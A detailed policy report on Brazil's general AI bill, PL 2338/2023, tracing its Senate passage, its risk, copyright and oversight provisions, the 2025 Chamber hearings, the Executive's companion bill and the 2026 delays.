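# The Lula government's position on Brazil's AI bill in the Chamber of Deputies

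## What the Senate approved and how the Chamber can change it

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) would create Brazil's general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, and it has been before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, since March 2025. The dispute is over whether the Chamber should pass the Senate's version unchanged or rewrite its rules on risky uses of AI, payment for copyrighted works and oversight. There is also disagreement over what President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government asked the Chamber to do.

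### From the jurists' commission to the Senate vote

According to a timeline by CGI.br (2024), Brazil's internet steering committee, the Chamber acted first, passing PL 21/2020, an earlier AI bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, in September 2021. The Senate then asked a commission of jurists to prepare a replacement, and the commission worked from March to December 2022. In May 2023, Rodrigo Pacheco, then President of the Senate, filed PL 2338/2023, based on the commission's proposals. A temporary Senate committee took up the bill that August.

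The committee's rapporteur, who drafts its report and any changes to the bill, was Eduardo Gomes, an opposition senator who had led the previous government's bench in Congress. He published a provisional draft in April 2024 and revised it in June, July, November and December. Senators filed 198 amendments in the committee, which postponed a vote planned for July.

The Senate committee approved the report on 5 December by symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed texts in which members' individual votes are not recorded. The full Senate did the same on 10 December. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta as opposed. In the same vote, the Senate archived the Chamber's own 2021 bill.

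### The risk rules

Senator Gomes's report of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, contains the full draft that the committee approved two days later with a few changes. The full Senate then adjusted only the wording of Article 44. The risk rules are in the first 25 articles, and the late changes removed one item from them.

The bill classifies AI by risk, based on how it is used. The news site Brasil de Fato gave the example of facial recognition, which could be low risk when used to unlock a phone and high risk when used for mass surveillance.

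Article 13 prohibits uses of "excessive risk". Nobody may develop or use a system designed to push people into harmful behaviour, to exploit their vulnerabilities to that end, to predict from personality or past conduct who will commit a crime, or to help produce child sexual abuse material. Public bodies may not use illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens' social behaviour to decide their access to services. The article also bans autonomous weapons. It bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with four exceptions: criminal investigations with a judge's prior order, searches for victims and missing people, suspects caught in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison, and the capture of fugitives or people under warrant. André Fernandes, of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato that police use of facial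 recognition should need a judge's authorisation in every case.

Article 14 lists twelve "high risk" uses, which are lawful but carry extra duties. They include the control of water, power and traffic networks, student admissions, recruitment, access to essential services, court work, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis, emotion recognition and border control. The list does not name credit scoring, and CGI.br included this omission among the controversial points in July 2024.

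Article 15 lets the SIA, the national system of regulators that the bill would create, add uses to the high-risk list if they meet at least one of a set of criteria, such as serious potential for harm or significant effects on a vulnerable group. Under Article 16, regulators of particular sectors decide exactly which systems in their fields count as high risk, while the coordinating authority issues general guidance and publishes the combined list. Any addition requires public participation and an analysis of regulatory impact.

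A vendor of software that screens job applicants, for example, may assess its risk level before selling it, but Article 12 makes this assessment voluntary. Such software is fairly clearly high-risk, because Article 14 lists the screening, filtering and evaluation of candidates. An exception covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the result, so a tool that only converts CVs into one format would probably be exempt, while one that ranks candidates would not. A vendor that disagrees with its classification can petition the sector regulator and attach its own assessment.

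Once the software counts as high risk, Article 18 divides the duties between the vendor and the employer. The vendor, as developer, must keep records of how it governed the system's development, test its security, work to prevent discriminatory bias and give the employer enough information to interpret the results. The employer must document its tests and the degree of human supervision, and check the results for unlawful discrimination. An employer that substantially modifies the software, or uses it for another purpose, takes on the developer's duties. Article 25 adds an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines the system's effects on fundamental rights and the measures to reduce those effects.

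The applicant has a right under Article 5 to know that she is dealing with an AI system and not to suffer unlawful discrimination. Because the use is high risk, Article 6 also lets her ask for an explanation, contest the outcome and have a human review it. But the review depends on "context, risk and the state of the art", and Article 8 waives human supervision where it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, if the company adopts an effective alternative.

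### The copyright articles

The copyright section runs from Article 62 to Article 66, according to *Indicação nº 76/2026* (2026), a paper from the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, a lawyers' institute that opposes moves in the Chamber to delete the section. The opening of Article 62, reproduced in slides on the Câmara dos Deputados site, requires developers to publish an online summary of any protected content used to develop their systems.

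Article 63 allows research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives, libraries and educational bodies free use of protected works for text and data mining, the automated extraction of patterns from large amounts of material. Congresso em Foco, a political news site, listed the conditions on the day of the vote. The user must have obtained the work legitimately and have no commercial aim, and the main purpose must not be to reproduce, display or distribute the work. The use must also go no further than its purpose requires and must not unjustifiably harm the owner's economic interests.

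Outside those cases, the opt-out in Article 64 lets owners prohibit the use of their works. Article 65 gives owners a right to payment when a developer uses their works to build a system it offers commercially. The section also protects people's image and voice.

According to *Memorando Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a memo by the law firm Campos Thomaz, Pacheco's first version authorised automated use of works by AI systems, in line with existing copyright law. Late in the Senate debate, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment with a similar, broad exception. It would have allowed developers to mine works for any AI research or development, as long as they had lawful access to the works, stored their copies securely and kept them no longer than necessary. Gomes rejected the amendment.

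Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, raised another objection in the committee's last debate, transcribed in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He agreed that creators needed protection but wanted it in the copyright law, because two special laws on the same subject could conflict. Humberto Costa, a senator from Lula's Workers' Party (PT), answered the broader case for free use by arguing that information is AI's raw material, as iron is for a metalworks, and that those who take it should pay for it.

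The articles that artists came to the Senate to support do not include the strongest protection, a requirement to get the author's prior permission. The Culture Ministry compared them with current law in a September 2025 presentation, and the slides are on the site of the Câmara dos Deputados. Current law generally requires the author's prior and express permission, and the ministry counted six or more breaches of copyright law for each work used in training without it. Its table matched Articles 64 and 65 to the rights to prohibit use and to receive payment, but left the entry for prior permission blank.

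### Oversight and penalties

The SIA is a network of existing public bodies. Congresso em Foco reported after the vote that the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, would coordinate it. The ANPD would have no hierarchical power over the sector regulators, which keep the main role in their own fields. It would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish only where an economic activity has no regulator of its own. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed three seats for business confederations, but Gomes refused because he saw the SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies, not as a forum for interest groups. President Lula returned to this part of the text in a separate bill in December 2025.

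Article 50 of Gomes's draft sets out the penalties and allows a company that carries out the voluntary risk assessment to count it in its favour. Gomes rejected an amendment to stop penalties from accumulating for the same conduct, as he had similar ones before.

### What the Senate gave up to reach a deal

Much of this is milder than earlier drafts. Gomes turned the preliminary risk assessment from an obligation into good practice and trimmed the requirements for impact assessments. He wrote that he had loosened these rules "considerably" out of respect for economic freedom. The 28 November version extended the simplified regimes, under which the SIA can relax a company's obligations, to industrial innovation and projects that match the government's industrial priorities. It also removed most of the worker protections in Article 58, including measures against mass dismissals and human review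 of automated decisions about workers. An applicant rejected by high-risk software still has the general right to review in Article 6, but Costa failed to restore a specific guarantee for workers whom a system disciplines or dismisses.

An earlier draft classed the AI systems of internet applications as high risk, which would have covered services such as Google and Facebook. On 3 December Gomes removed them from the list, calling the passage too generic and citing freedom of expression. The high-risk classification had been the big technology companies' main worry, according to Congresso em Foco.

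The last concessions concerned "information integrity", the bill's term for an environment in which people can find reliable, diverse and accurate information. In his report of 3 December, Gomes defended risk to information integrity, free expression and democracy as a criterion for classifying further uses as high-risk, and noted that the UN and the G20 had adopted the concept. Two days later he deleted that criterion and Article 31, which required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity before putting a system on the market. He also accepted an amendment from Marcos Rogério, which he had rejected on 3 December, adding an article against restrictive readings of free expression. Rogério had argued that nobody could be trusted to decide which information had integrity. Information integrity remained one of the bill's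 founding principles in Article 2, where it guides interpretation but imposes no specific duty.

Business groups had some reason to be content with the Senate text. Gomes thanked the bank federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp for their support, and said that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) had indicated "convergence" with the text while making recommendations. The CNI and the technology companies still later pressed the Chamber for further changes.

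### The government's part in the deal

In a November 2024 opinion article in Brasil de Fato, the researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins accused the government of helping to weaken the bill. They wrote that the government had quietly supported Gomes's stronger drafts, then changed sides within days when the economic and industry ministries joined the talks. They said its new position favoured wider exceptions and a closed list of high-risk uses.

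The charge is plausible, but Valente and Martins named no official and cited no document. The draft of 28 November did include the wider exceptions, and the closed list never appeared. The exceptions' references to industrial policy are consistent with influence from the ministries that the two blamed, but senators and companies were also pressing for looser rules.

The final week is better documented. A report by the state news agency Agência Brasil, republished by Brasil de Fato, described the committee vote as the product of an agreement between government and opposition. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, defended the agreement, saying that the rapporteur had dropped one "somewhat confusing" provision to build unity and that the principle of information integrity was unharmed. He had been less satisfied in the committee, where, according to the Senado Federal transcript,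 he praised the report, above all for its protection of copyright, but said he wanted the full Senate to debate the two amendments behind the last concessions. Another senator, Chico Rodrigues, credited the minister Alexandre Padilha with coordinating the effort and said that Lula's government needed to deliver an approved bill.

On 10 December the PT requested a separate vote on an amendment by its senator Rogério Carvalho. It and the other parties then withdrew their requests, and the concessions stayed in the bill. The text that officials later defended in the Chamber was therefore a compromise that the government's own leader had helped pass.

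### How the Chamber can change the text

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 for review under Article 65 of the Constitution. If the Chamber approves the text unchanged, it goes to the President to sign or veto. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which has the last word (Congresso em Foco, 2025). The Senate can accept the Chamber's changes or restore its own wording. If Congress had used the Chamber's 2021 bill instead, the deputies would have had the last word.

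A request to keep the text intact therefore matters, because even a small improvement would require another vote in the Senate. The rule also limits what opponents of the text can achieve in the Chamber, since senators can undo any cut to the copyright articles if their majority of December 2024 still holds. On 5 December, Gomes called the committee's vote a first step, after which he expected the Chamber to hold its own debate and send the bill back to the Senate.

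## What the government and industry asked of the Chamber in 2025

The Chamber sent the bill to a temporary special committee in April 2025. Luísa Canziani, of the centrist PSD, chaired it, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the centre-right PP, became rapporteur. The second vice-chair was Reginaldo Lopes, from Lula's PT. The committee's work plan (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, Ribeiro's report by 25 November and a committee vote in November or December. At the hearings, several officials praised the Senate text, though most of them also proposed changes. Industry wanted larger changes, and some officials agreed with it on oversight.

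### The hearings and who spoke

Data Privacy Brasil, a research and teaching organisation that works on data protection, followed the hearings from May to September. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, sorted the speakers into sectors by the affiliation on the guest lists. They started with the second hearing because the first only dealt with the work plan. The private sector accounted for 33.1% of the participation, government for 27.7%, civil society for 21.6% and the technical and scientific community for 15%. Four of the six speakers on competitiveness on 12 August came from companies and business associations, and none came from civil society.

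These percentages are approximate. They match a simple average of the figures for each hearing, so a session with five speakers counts as much as one with eight. The tables also leave out the 10 September hearing on generative AI, copyright and information integrity. Five of its seven speakers came from civil society organisations, including journalists' and artists' associations, and none came from a company. Adding it by the same method would raise civil society's share to about 26% and lower the private sector's to about 30%. In one hearing, the tables count the telecoms association Conexis as civil society, although it is classified as private in the list of participants.

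A head count also leaves out anything companies said elsewhere. Members of Congress and representatives of three state governments met Silicon Valley companies from 22 to 25 September to discuss AI and the bill, according to a cable from Brazil's consulate in San Francisco (Consbras São Francisco, *Comissão especial sobre IA*, 2025). The committee held regional seminars from 10 October, which Canziani said would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil.

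### What officials asked for

Marina Pita, a director in the digital policy office of Secom, the Presidency's communications secretariat, gave the Senate text its warmest praise. Rodrigues and colleagues list her as a speaker on 17 June. In her undated slides, *Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, she wrote that the Senate had done good work, listened to many sectors and made the text more flexible and better suited to Brazil. She listed about twenty provisions she thought supported innovation, including lighter duties for small companies.

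Pita also answered the claim that regulation would hold Brazil back. Citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, she attributed Europe's weakness in technology to other causes, such as fragmented capital markets and punitive bankruptcy laws. She then described cases of harm, including that of the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which agreed to pay $365,000 after its hiring software automatically rejected older applicants.

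Two of her slides suggest that Secom was not fully satisfied. One reproduced Article 31, a duty to reduce foreseeable risks, which the Senate had cut, but included no request for the Chamber to restore it. Another described deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) as an issue that still had to mature, but one whose harm came so fast that it needed a precautionary rule.

Her superior João Brant, Secom's secretary for digital policies, came back with proposals on 10 September. The transcript, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), shows him supporting one of the Senate's main choices. He said that the bill should not deal with disinformation, and that he was sure the deputies meant to keep it that way. He also defended information integrity as a founding principle. But he called the provisions on deepfakes "insufficient" and suggested these additions:

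- a right, in the article on people's rights, to protection of one's image against deepfakes
- a stronger ban, under excessive risk, on deepfakes of child sexual abuse
- a new ban on intimate deepfakes made without consent
- a label on synthetic content, under Article 19, that also covers the person shown and whether they consented
- explicit protection for free expression, satire, parody and criticism
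- some liability for AI systems that generate criminal deepfakes using public figures or brands.

Brant admitted that the last point was difficult. He argued that a social network may not know that a video is fraudulent, whereas a generative system makes the video because someone asked it to. He called the list preliminary because a Presidency working group of twenty jurists and specialists would later give Ribeiro its own contributions. He also said the government wanted the text to do more to promote AI development.

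The ministries made more requests on 16 September. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, sets out the changes that Renan Gaya of the Management ministry wanted, with draft wording for several of them. Gaya asked for lighter rules for small municipalities and narrower rules on high-risk public services. He also wanted to turn Article 69, which requires government AI systems to seek to stimulate Brazilian AI, into a guideline. Hermano Tercius, telecommunications secretary at the Communications ministry, asked for a clearer role for sector regulators and a provision recognising telecoms networks as a basis for AI. Alexandre Amorim, head of the state data-processing company Serpro, praised the bill's treatment of rights but wanted a closer analysis of what counts as high risk.

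In its slides of 19 August, *Oportunidades de fomento à Infraestrutura de IA no Brasil* (2025), the Finance ministry proposed tax relief for data-centre equipment in return for renewable energy, investment in research and capacity for the domestic market. The last slide also listed security and the protection of fundamental rights among the ingredients of AI development, but the ministry took no position on the Senate text. The ministries of Justice, Industry, Science and Human Rights also sent speakers. Rodrigues and colleagues summarised the arguments without speakers' names, so their report does not link those ministries to particular requests.

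No one from the Casa Civil, the chief-of-staff ministry that coordinates the government's position, appears on their list or on the panel of 10 September. The officials who spoke presented their own ministries' concerns, and none of the statements described here amounts to a government-wide request to pass the text unchanged.

The PT deputies who spoke on 10 September also expected the Chamber to work on the text. Pedro Uczai said much good had come from the Senate and asked how the deputies could improve the bill. He chaired the end of the session, where he checked with Ribeiro that the Senate's bill was the starting point and asked the organisations present to send draft wording that would improve it while keeping what mattered. Denise Pessôa, who chaired the Chamber's culture committee, focused on copyright and on transparency about training data. Lopes and Orlando Silva, a deputy allied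 with the government, were among those who had requested the hearing.

### Risk classification

Industry's main complaint about the risk rules was that they were too broad and too vague. The CNI, the industry confederation, presented the fullest list of requests on 12 August. In the slides, *Considerações competitividade e ecossistema PL 2.338/2023*, Pontes (2025) asked the Chamber to regulate only high-risk and excessive-risk uses. He also asked for fewer algorithmic impact assessments, and for flexibility for off-the-shelf software and for AI inside products that other rules already cover.

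Pontes's examples came from industry and included drowsy-driver detectors, driverless factory vehicles and weeding robots. He argued that a law covering such systems from design to use would raise costs and drive away developers and investment. He also objected to the principles of precaution and prevention, which he considered wrongly imported from environmental law. Some of these examples do not help his case, since a failure in a driverless vehicle or a drowsiness detector can injure someone. But they show why manufacturers worried about having to follow two sets of safety rules for one machine.

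IBM's Jonathan Goudinho made a narrower criticism on 16 September. Article 15 requires regulators to consider criteria such as a system's potential for harm and whether its effects are reversible. He wanted the law to set minimum standards for these criteria, with scales of severity or probability like those in ordinary risk management. He also said responsibility could fall on the wrong company. In his example, a developer sells access to one language model, which a shop uses for customer service and a hospital uses for diagnosis. Only the hospital's use is high risk, and only the hospital controls it, yet Article 25 requires both the developer and the user to assess the impact. Goudinho proposed that the developer supply the information and the user carry out the assessment. He also asked for a "safe harbour" that would presume companies compliant if they followed international standards.

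Marcos Ferrari of Conexis went further and asked the Chamber to exempt the telecoms sector from the law. He accepted that networks were critical infrastructure, but said AI that reroutes traffic after a fault does not affect anyone's fundamental rights. His draft would also have exempted any system that uses only a company's internal operational data. That exemption could apply well beyond telecoms, because an employer's records of its own staff might count as such data.

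Google, Meta and the software associations Brasscom, ABES and Assespro took part in the hearings. Rodrigues and colleagues report that some speakers feared barriers to new developers and extra costs, but the anonymised summary does not show which of these bodies said so.

The closest thing to a general government answer is in Pita's slides, which describe the text as already flexible, with duties graded by risk. The Management ministry gave a more complicated answer on 16 September. Gaya wanted the preliminary risk assessment, which the Senate had made voluntary, to become compulsory again in a simplified form, with an official method ready within two years. This would have reversed one of the Senate's concessions to business.

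However, Gaya wanted lighter rules for the state's own systems. He proposed that AI used to decide access to essential services count as high risk only if it acted with a high degree of autonomy and determined a decision that could restrict someone's rights. The Senate text would probably treat software that recommends ending a family's benefit as high risk when an official makes the final decision, while under Gaya's wording it might not count. He also wanted to limit human review to fully automated decisions and give people only an explanation when software supported an official. The ministry had a direct interest because it coordinates AI in federal public services, and Gaya counted 117 AI systems in operation across 42 public bodies.

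Carneiro and Fernandes record no reply from any ministry to Conexis's request for an exemption or to IBM's proposals. Ribeiro did respond, agreeing with Goudinho that the definitions had to be more precise and saying that "unacceptable risk" would be a better term than "excessive risk".

The Chamber also heard calls for stricter rules. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders asked it to classify systems that give access to news as high risk and to delete Article 77, which leaves AI for moderating and recommending content to a separate law. She said pressure from the platforms had led the Senate to leave these systems out of the high-risk category and to include Article 77. She added that high-risk systems could still operate but would need stronger measures to reduce harm. Brant did not address either request in his remarks that day. Amorim later said that separate legislation on online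 content was appropriate, but that delay in passing it caused uncertainty.

### Payment for copyrighted works

The CNI warned that restrictions on training with protected works could make Brazilian AI unviable and increase dependence on foreign systems. Pontes asked for copyright rules that would allow training on Brazilian works. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, most technology companies said that broad licensing in advance was unworkable. These companies proposed an electronic opt-out, in which a website tells automated collectors not to take its content, and payment based on an AI system's output or made through collective schemes. Luís Moncau of Google and Margarete Kang of Meta spoke in the copyright hearing, on 26 August and 2 September respectively, but the report does not name either company as holding this position.

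The objection to advance licensing does not fit the Senate text very well, because Article 64 lets copyright owners opt out and nothing in the section restores a requirement to get the author's permission first. The disagreement over Article 65, which requires commercial developers to pay for the works they use, is harder to resolve.

Sérgio Branco, a director of the non-profit Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS) in Rio de Janeiro, argued on 10 September that such payment could defeat its own purpose. He cited Article 5 of the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, under which the extent of an author's protection depends on the law of the country where she claims it. A Brazilian novelist who objects to the use of her books abroad must therefore sue there, under that country's rules. If Brazil charges too much for training, Branco said, developers will train their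 systems in countries that charge nothing, so the novelist will receive no payment and Brazil will not develop competitive systems of its own.

He also objected that payment under Article 65 would go to rights holders, who are often publishers, record companies or producers rather than the people who made the work. He questioned whether training "reproduces" a work in the legal sense or only extracts data from it, and said this technical question needed more debate.

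Branco wanted text and data mining to be free in general, with payment where owners had opted out or where a work needed a licence, for instance because it was behind a paywall. He proposed replacing Article 63's ban on commercial aims with a test of whether the use competes with the work's normal exploitation. He also wanted the law to define an output that substantially reproduces a protected work as an infringement, even if the training was lawful.

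Journalists and artists answered him in the same hearing. Victor Drummond, speaking for Interartis, an association of about 3,000 actors and other performers, disagreed that payment would fail to solve the social problem. He said Brazilian law gives actors no continuing payment when others reuse their performances, and a collective association could distribute money from AI companies directly to them. During the pandemic, 1,200 of his members had asked the association for help to buy food, and it could pay only about a hundred. Drummond called the Senate's text a middle way, more favorable to AI companies than the existing copyright law, which he said would produce an enormous number of lawsuits if lawyers used it fully.

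Carla Egydio of Ajor, which represents 155 digital news outlets, disputed the idea that Brazilian developers would struggle to pay. She said the companies using journalists' work were mainly large, well-funded foreign ones, and that a public licensing policy could help small Brazilian developers. She asked for collective bargaining because, she said, only the biggest publishers could negotiate otherwise. Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of Fenaj, the national journalists' federation, asked for compulsory payment and suggested a levy on large technology companies. He said Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023.

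Brant answered Branco's point about training abroad by saying that developers could leave Brazil under any model, including the opt-out that its supporters wanted in place of payment. He added that rights holders in the European Union reported that opting out had not worked because the two sides had such unequal power. He cited the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*, which is suing OpenAI. He said the paper had been seeking an agreement when OpenAI stopped answering its emails, yet the company kept collecting the paper's content about 45,000 times a month despite the paywall. He wanted arbitration that would give the weaker party some power.

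Branco agreed that Brant was right and that the problem was not simple, but still thought innovation needed flexible rules on training. Brant's reply weakens the case for switching to an opt-out but does not remove the difference in cost. A developer has more reason to leave a country that charges for most works than one that charges for a few.

Brant called the Senate's model "quite protective" of creators and asked the deputies not to lose what was good in it when they amended it. This was the clearest defence of the copyright section by a government official at the hearing, though it still assumed that the Chamber might change the section.

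Diogo Cortiz, a researcher at the Catholic university PUC-SP, pointed out a gap that affected both sides. The articles concentrate on training, but many AI systems now also search the web when a user asks a question. A developer can list the works in its training data, as Article 62 requires, but cannot list in advance what a system will read to answer future questions. A news site may therefore lose readers to a system that never trained on its stories. Cortiz thought payment might be easier in these cases, since a system can show how much of an answer came from each source it consulted.

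Ribeiro left the question open. He asked how anyone would charge for training, and worried that developers would license famous works and leave small creators with nothing. Six days later, the researcher Dora Kaufman told the committee that the copyright articles could kill generative AI in Brazil. In response, Ribeiro stressed her warning that creators' resistance to AI might harm their own work, and said he feared that Brazil would isolate itself and become only a consumer of the technology.

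### Oversight

The CNI wanted the central authority in the SIA, the bill's network of regulators, only to coordinate. Sector bodies would carry out inspections and write the technical rules, which would prevail over general ones, and companies would not be penalized twice for the same conduct. The Senate had already denied the ANPD, the data protection authority, hierarchical power over the sector regulators. But Kaufman argued that the wording was unclear, because the bill gives many tasks, from risk classification to certification, to a "competent authority" that she took to be the ANPD. She proposed that the SIA's members elect a coordinator every two years and that ministries regulate sectors that have no agency.

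Industry had support inside the state on this point. Tercius, for the Communications ministry, asked for text giving sector agencies precedence over the coordinating agency on specific issues. Alexandre Freire, a board member of the telecoms regulator Anatel, called the bill "virtuous" but wanted the Chamber to remove the idea of a single supervisory authority. He gave the example of data centres, which involve the telecoms, electricity and water regulators and which none of the three can regulate alone. Anatel stood to keep more power without a single authority, and its view is not necessarily the government's.

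Gaya argued for sector agencies together with a central regulator, which was closer to the Senate's design. Amorim wanted Serpro and Dataprev, another state technology company, to join the SIA, and suggested a provisional version to test the rules before the law took full effect. The officials disagreed about how much authority the central regulator should have, and Carneiro and Fernandes record no attempt by any of them to resolve this.

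Ribeiro had the opposite concern from industry. He said the law had to make clear who was in charge, because a coordinator without power might be ineffective when a case fell between two agencies, and he suggested a council that the agencies would take turns leading. On 8 December, the Presidency sent Congress a separate bill to establish the SIA, according to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a paper from the lawyers' institute IAB.

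## The government's own bill and the delayed vote, December 2025 to December 2026

President Lula sent PL 6237/2025 to Congress on 8 December 2025 with Message 1.845. Two regulation-tracking services confirm the bill's number, Digital Policy Alert in *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* and MLex in *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*. Most of the bill's 14 articles set out which public bodies would oversee AI and what each could do. It bans no uses of AI and has no copyright rules, so it could only work alongside the Senate's bill, PL 2338/2023. Digital Policy Alert lists no step after the bill's introduction. It is unclear whether the Chamber formally attached PL 6237/2025 to the Senate's bill, which would make deputies consider the two together.

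### A council of ministers above the regulators

The Executive's bill differs from the Senate text mainly in who coordinates the SIA. The Senate text gives that job to the ANPD, while the Executive's bill gives it to a new council, the Conselho Brasileiro para Inteligência Artificial (CBIA). Marques Junior (2025), a director of the lawyers' institute IAB, reproduced the full bill in a paper for the institute.

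| | Senate text | Executive's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | ANPD | CBIA: the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD |
| Other councils | One for cooperation among regulators, one of experts | Two advisory committees: one of business, civil society and people affected by AI, one of experts |
| Sectors with a regulator | The sector regulator makes and enforces the rules | The same, within general rules from the ANPD and guidelines from the CBIA |
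| Activities without a regulator | ANPD | ANPD |
| New high-risk uses | Regulators decide, after public participation | The same, but the CBIA can require them to open a review |

The council would approve the strategic guidelines that the ANPD and the sector regulators have to carry out, but it could not fine a company or decide a case. The head of the ANPD might hold only one of its six seats. The council would have to consult the rest of the SIA on the guidelines before approving them, but would not have to follow the advice. The government would also choose which sector regulators belong to the SIA and who sits on the advisory committees.

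This would give ministers considerable influence over how an independent agency regulates AI. But the council would partly address Ribeiro's worry that nobody would clearly be in charge, since it would set guidelines for coordinating the sector agencies' work. The ANPD could also sign agreements with those agencies on who does what. However, if two agencies still disagree, the bill does not clearly give anyone the power to settle the matter.

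Suppose a consumer group wants to add credit scoring to the Senate's high-risk list, which does not name it. The group could ask for the change, but only the council, the ANPD or a sector regulator such as the Central Bank could formally propose it. The council could require the Central Bank to open a review but could not dictate the result. The Central Bank would analyse the regulatory impact, consult the public and the rest of the SIA, and then decide. If it added credit scoring, it would have to give lenders time to adapt, and the ANPD would publish the use in a combined list.

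Industry got some of what it had asked for at the hearings. Article 7 would require regulators to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm from a new high-risk use, which is close to IBM's request, although the article sets no scale for either. Regulators would also have to consider companies' practical difficulties. Business would have representatives on an advisory committee, whereas Senator Gomes had refused it seats in the SIA.

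In other respects the bill went against industry. The CNI had wanted sector regulators' technical rules to prevail over general ones, but Article 8 would require the sector rules to respect the ANPD's binding general rules. The ANPD's rules would cover what companies disclose, how they assess a system's impact and how they report serious incidents. Article 12 would let a sector regulator require a qualified technical officer before a high-risk system goes on the market. Article 11 would let Cade, the competition authority, order developers of high-risk systems to give it access to their training data when investigating suspected breaches of competition law.

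The Executive's bill restores few of the protections that the Senate gave up. The council would write guidelines on reducing job losses, retraining workers and respecting collective bargaining, but employers would not be specifically required to have a person review an automated dismissal. Article 7 also omits information integrity, which Gomes deleted as a criterion for adding high-risk uses.

### Why the President sent a separate bill

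Three ministers signed the memorandum that accompanied the bill: Esther Dweck of Management, Sidônio Palmeira of Secom and Ricardo Lewandowski of Justice. They noted that PL 2338/2023 had begun in the Senate and gave the state new tasks in promoting and regulating AI. They therefore thought it "necessary and opportune" for the Executive to propose how it should organise itself to carry them out.

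The ministers cited no article of the Constitution. The probable basis is Article 61, which lets only the President propose laws that create ministries and other federal administrative bodies. A senator filed PL 2338/2023, so an opponent could ask the courts to strike down the parts that set up new bodies inside the Executive or give existing ones new duties. A bill from the President would remove that objection, at least for the structure it covers.

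The procedural problem explains why the President had to send a bill, but not why the bill differs from the Senate text. The government could have fixed the procedure and kept the Senate's structure, but the new council is a substantive change. Marques Junior also wrote that the proposal changes the provisions of PL 2338/2023, and he asked the IAB's AI committee for a legal opinion on the proposal.

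The two bills also depend on each other. The Executive's bill gives regulators the power to punish and refers several times to duties "in this Law", but it contains no scale of penalties and few duties for companies. If Congress passed it alone, regulators would have very little to enforce. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the two laws would differ on who coordinates the SIA. The obvious solution is for Ribeiro to merge them, which would mean amending the Senate text and sending it back to the Senate.

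Commentators mostly treated the Executive's bill as an addition to the Senate's, PL 2338/2023. The Brazilian Report, in *Lula presents Congress with AI bill*, described it as an attempt to settle a growing dispute between institutions while leaving the most sensitive restrictions to the Senate bill. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, also called the Executive's bill complementary. It mainly criticized the Senate text, warning that if the Chamber left it unchanged, it could create unpredictability instead of the predictability it was meant to provide.

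The memorandum contains no request that the Chamber keep or change the rest of the Senate text. The signatures show which parts of the government backed the new structure. Neither the Casa Civil nor the Communications ministry, which had wanted sector agencies to take precedence, signed the memorandum.

### The postponements of 2026

Ribeiro's report and the committee vote were both due by the end of 2025, but neither came on time. By June 2026 the bill seemed close to a vote again, and on 7 June *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the week's main items in Congress.

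Two days later Hugo Motta, the Chamber's Speaker, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, quoted him as saying that Ribeiro had not finished the report, the agenda was blocked, and the Chamber was still talking to the Senate. An agenda is blocked when overdue urgent bills prevent deputies from voting on most others. Correio do Povo, in *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, also reported that the vote depended on agreement with the Senate.

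The talks with the Senate suggest that Motta expected the Chamber to change the text, because only an amended bill would need the senators' agreement.

In July 2026, the news site Startupi reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The site added that companies would meanwhile have no general AI law but would still have to meet the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign.

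On 23 June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower AI bill on consumers' rights, according to TeleSíntese, in *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for algorithmic discrimination. Much of this overlaps with the Senate text, so a separate law could reduce the pressure on the Chamber to finish the larger bill, or make the two harder to reconcile.

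### What the government asked for in August 2026

On 3 August, two officials explained the government's position to the Conselho de Comunicação Social, Congress's advisory council on the media. Marcos Souza, the Culture ministry's secretary for copyright, described the bill in his slides as "parked" in the special committee. The slides, *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023* (2026), list six copyright proposals that the government had given Ribeiro. Most respond to objections from the 2025 hearings.

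Two of the provisions are meant to get money to individual creators, because critics had said that publishers and record companies would collect it. The first would give individuals a right to payment that they could not sign away, since writers' contracts often transfer their rights to publishers. The second would require individuals and very small businesses to collect through an association that negotiates for its members. Larger rights holders could still license their works directly or as part of a database.

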